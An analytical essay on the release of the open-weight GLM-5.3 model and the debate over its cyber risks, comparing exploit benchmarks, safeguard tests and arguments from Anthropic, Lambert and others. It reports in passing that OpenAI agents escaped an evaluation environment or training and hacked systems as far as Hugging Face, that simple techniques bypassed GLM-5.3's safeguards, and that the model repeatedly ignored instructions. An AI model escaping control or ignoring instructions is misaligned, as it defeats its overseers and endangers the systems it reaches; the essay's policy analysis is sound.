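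| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4 | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5 | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0 | Z.ai |

The Kimi K3 score comes from a separate CAISI evaluation, and Z.ai's figures come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The two testers' scores for GLM-5.2 differ by three points, so comparisons between their results are rough. Still, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview just over four months after Anthropic announced that model, though the best closed models had moved well ahead again by then.

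Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, without changing the architecture. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its skill at exploiting them rose by more than the company had intended. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Training a model to help defenders can evidently make it much more useful to attackers.

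### What an open model did for Hugging Face

Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 about a month after its release, when closed models' safeguards blocked their attempts to analyse the July break-in. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the OpenAI agents responsible had escaped from ExploitGym, an environment for evaluating hacking skills. According to an account published by ChinaTalk, the models instead broke out during training, hacked OpenAI's internal systems first and reached Hugging Face over many weeks.

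The episode is good evidence that a capable open model can help defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence that defenders need published weights, because closed developers can also loosen their safeguards for people they trust. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register for their most cyber-capable models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June.

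A registered company could have used one of these models to analyse the break-in, but it would have had to register before the emergency and send stolen credentials and the attacker's data to another company. Hugging Face avoided both problems by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Open weights therefore add the most for defenders who need privacy, have no time to apply for vetted access or would not qualify for it. Wider vetted access would reduce that gain but not eliminate it.

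### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' report on the launch (2026), Z.ai planned to test and strengthen its safeguards while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public.

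Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and said its models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Sources disagree about the flaws' severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) counts 1,097 as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high.

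Z.ai found these flaws before it released GLM-5.3's weights, so they are little evidence of the benefit of publishing weights. A company that never released its model could offer maintainers the same scans. The extra benefit comes from use by defenders whom Z.ai would not have selected, or who don't want to show Z.ai their private code.

Two weeks is long enough to find some problems with a model but probably too short for most organisations to fix their own systems. Z.ai also had a commercial reason not to wait much longer. CAISI reports that the company earned $105 million in 2025 and that investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. A valuation that high depends on rapid growth, and well-received open models attract customers.

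### What Anthropic found

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference of six.

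A second test had 100 tasks based on open-source projects. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. In another trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour attending to it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

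In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison matters mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, which Vonk says costs about $1,200.

Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that the same capabilities can help defenders secure their systems. They did not estimate which effect was larger.

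Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits commercially from reporting that an open rival is dangerous and badly protected. But other testers support the finding about capability. On 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, the AI security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though the leading closed models did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

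### Lambert's reply

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert responded on 6 October in an essay called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. His main point, as Blanco (2026) summarises it in *GLM-5.3*, was that more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been released as an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have looked like "an acceleration" of existing trends.

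Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). By then security teams were dealing with what people called "Black October", when many critical flaws in widely used software were disclosed in quick succession. Lambert mostly stood by his argument, but wrote that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it handles software.

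Lambert also argues that an exploit is only one part of an attack. He cites the research group Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to create a web page that could take files from the computers of visitors using Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. This is a real obstacle, but a limited one, because criminals have been luring people to bad web pages for decades.

The two sides are closer than they sound. After GLM-5.3 launched, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that such models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lambert also predicted an acceleration. He and Brockman differ mainly over how bad it would be and whether it justifies restricting open models.

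DeepLearning.AI was more relaxed, suggesting that the alarm might exceed the threat. Its article cited joint US and UK tests in July in which Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. The article ended by urging developers to keep releasing models for everyone to study and modify. The result was fair evidence about Kimi K3, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 soon showed that it was a poor guide to open models in general.

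### Who benefits from each position

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia sells chips used to run these models, so cheap models may bring it more customers. Lambert helped develop the open-weight model Tulu 3, and DeepLearning.AI teaches people to build with AI, so both have professional reasons to want open models available.

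Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling access to closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and has published open ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the charge in a July statement. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The same requirement could still be harder for open models to meet, because testers would have to assume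 that users will remove the safeguards.

Amodei also disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the matter. Testing a model before release can show what it can do, but whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it also depends on how quickly people repair their systems, which a laboratory test can't measure.

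### What the incidents reveal

In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Their report came before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so it cannot be evidence about the effect of that release.

Black October is also hard to interpret. Lambert does not link it to GLM-5.3. A disclosure also differs from an attack, since defenders report flaws to get them fixed. A sudden increase in disclosures could mean that defenders are using AI successfully, that attackers are about to exploit unpatched software, or both. Lambert takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working.

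The lack of publicly traced attacks is stronger evidence against many attacks than against a few. A closed developer can search its records for misuse, but nobody has central records of what people do with downloaded weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators publicly trace 20% of serious attacks to the model used within the first few weeks. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in one serious attack, there would be an 80% chance that nobody had publicly traced it to the model by then. If they had used it in ten, the chance that none had been traced would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and for twenty it would be about 1%.

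So in early October, Lambert had fairly good reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 had caused a wave of serious attacks, but much less reason to doubt that it had contributed to a few. The example also assumes that attackers began at once, though some may have needed longer to prepare.

### What a head start is worth

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights became available around the end of August, so the head start lasted almost five months.

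Finding a flaw doesn't remove it, because someone has to write a patch and everyone affected has to install it. If organisations repair their flaws at a steady average rate, then

share still unrepaired = e^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the head start and T is the average time that a repair takes. With a head start of 4.7 months and an average repair time of three months, about 2,100 of 10,000 flaws would remain when the open model arrived. With an average repair time of a year, about 6,800 would remain. These repair times are invented, but they show why the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer defenders have become.

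For some systems, defenders lose their head start before the open model is released. Publishing a patch also shows attackers the flaw it fixes, and anyone who hasn't installed the patch remains exposed. ExploitBench gives models both the flaw and its patch, so a high score suggests that a model can help people attack systems that haven't been updated. Finding flaws faster than users can install the patches may temporarily increase the danger.

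Defenders may get another head start with each new generation of closed models, provided they have early access and open models continue to lag behind. A head start of 4 to 7 months would be long enough for a company that updates its software automatically, but a hospital whose equipment needs months of testing before any change might still be working through the previous repairs. Smaller organisations may not get vetted access, though they benefit when others fix the software they use.

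A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on tightening security. The commentary is probably right that open models will eventually match any of today's closed models. But a five-month delay is valuable if people use it to tighten security.

### Why biology may be different

The case for releasing cyber-capable models depends heavily on patching software quickly, and protection against disease takes much longer to develop. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

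A short head start also helps defenders less in biology than in software. In five months they can repair many software flaws, and each repair protects somebody, but a vaccine that takes two years to develop protects nobody until it is ready. The vaccine may also not work against a different virus, so defenders might have to start again.

There is much less evidence about what open models can do in biology than in hacking. AISI warns that its 4-to-7-month estimate applies only to cyber capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but did not check whether the answers were accurate. This finding is evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

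Developers can filter dangerous biology out of training data more easily than hacking skills. But if a model with that biological knowledge is released, defenders have no quick fix like a software patch.

### What remains unknown about safety researchers

Most of these cases involve people who protect computer systems, who could have used almost any open model that was capable enough and rarely refused requests. Safety researchers also benefited, though less visibly. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, without using Z.ai's service. To measure the closed models' full abilities, it needed versions with their external safeguards switched off, which only the developers could provide.

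These evaluations relied on the models' outputs and actions. They provide evidence for the value of independent testing, but little evidence about the value of reading activations or computing gradients in a more capable model. AISI does say that some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights.

GLM-5.3 gives safety researchers an unusual opportunity to study why a model ignores instructions. In separate tests, Irregular found that it did so repeatedly, and researchers would like to understand this behaviour before it appears in stronger systems. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, so researchers can give both models the same task and compare their activations to see what the extra training changed. But without the training data, they might find an internal difference and be unable to tell which part of the training caused it.

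Even a clear explanation of an open model might not apply to closed ones. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview built exploits at nearly the same rate, but two models can get the same score and still work quite differently inside. To test this, researchers would have to run the same internal experiments on open and closed models of similar ability and count how many findings hold for both. They could study the open models by downloading the weights, but studying the closed ones would require white-box access, which developers have rarely given to outsiders. Until someone makes that comparison, the lag in months is a reasonable guide to when attackers will get an ability, but a poor one to how much researchers can learn about the leading models.
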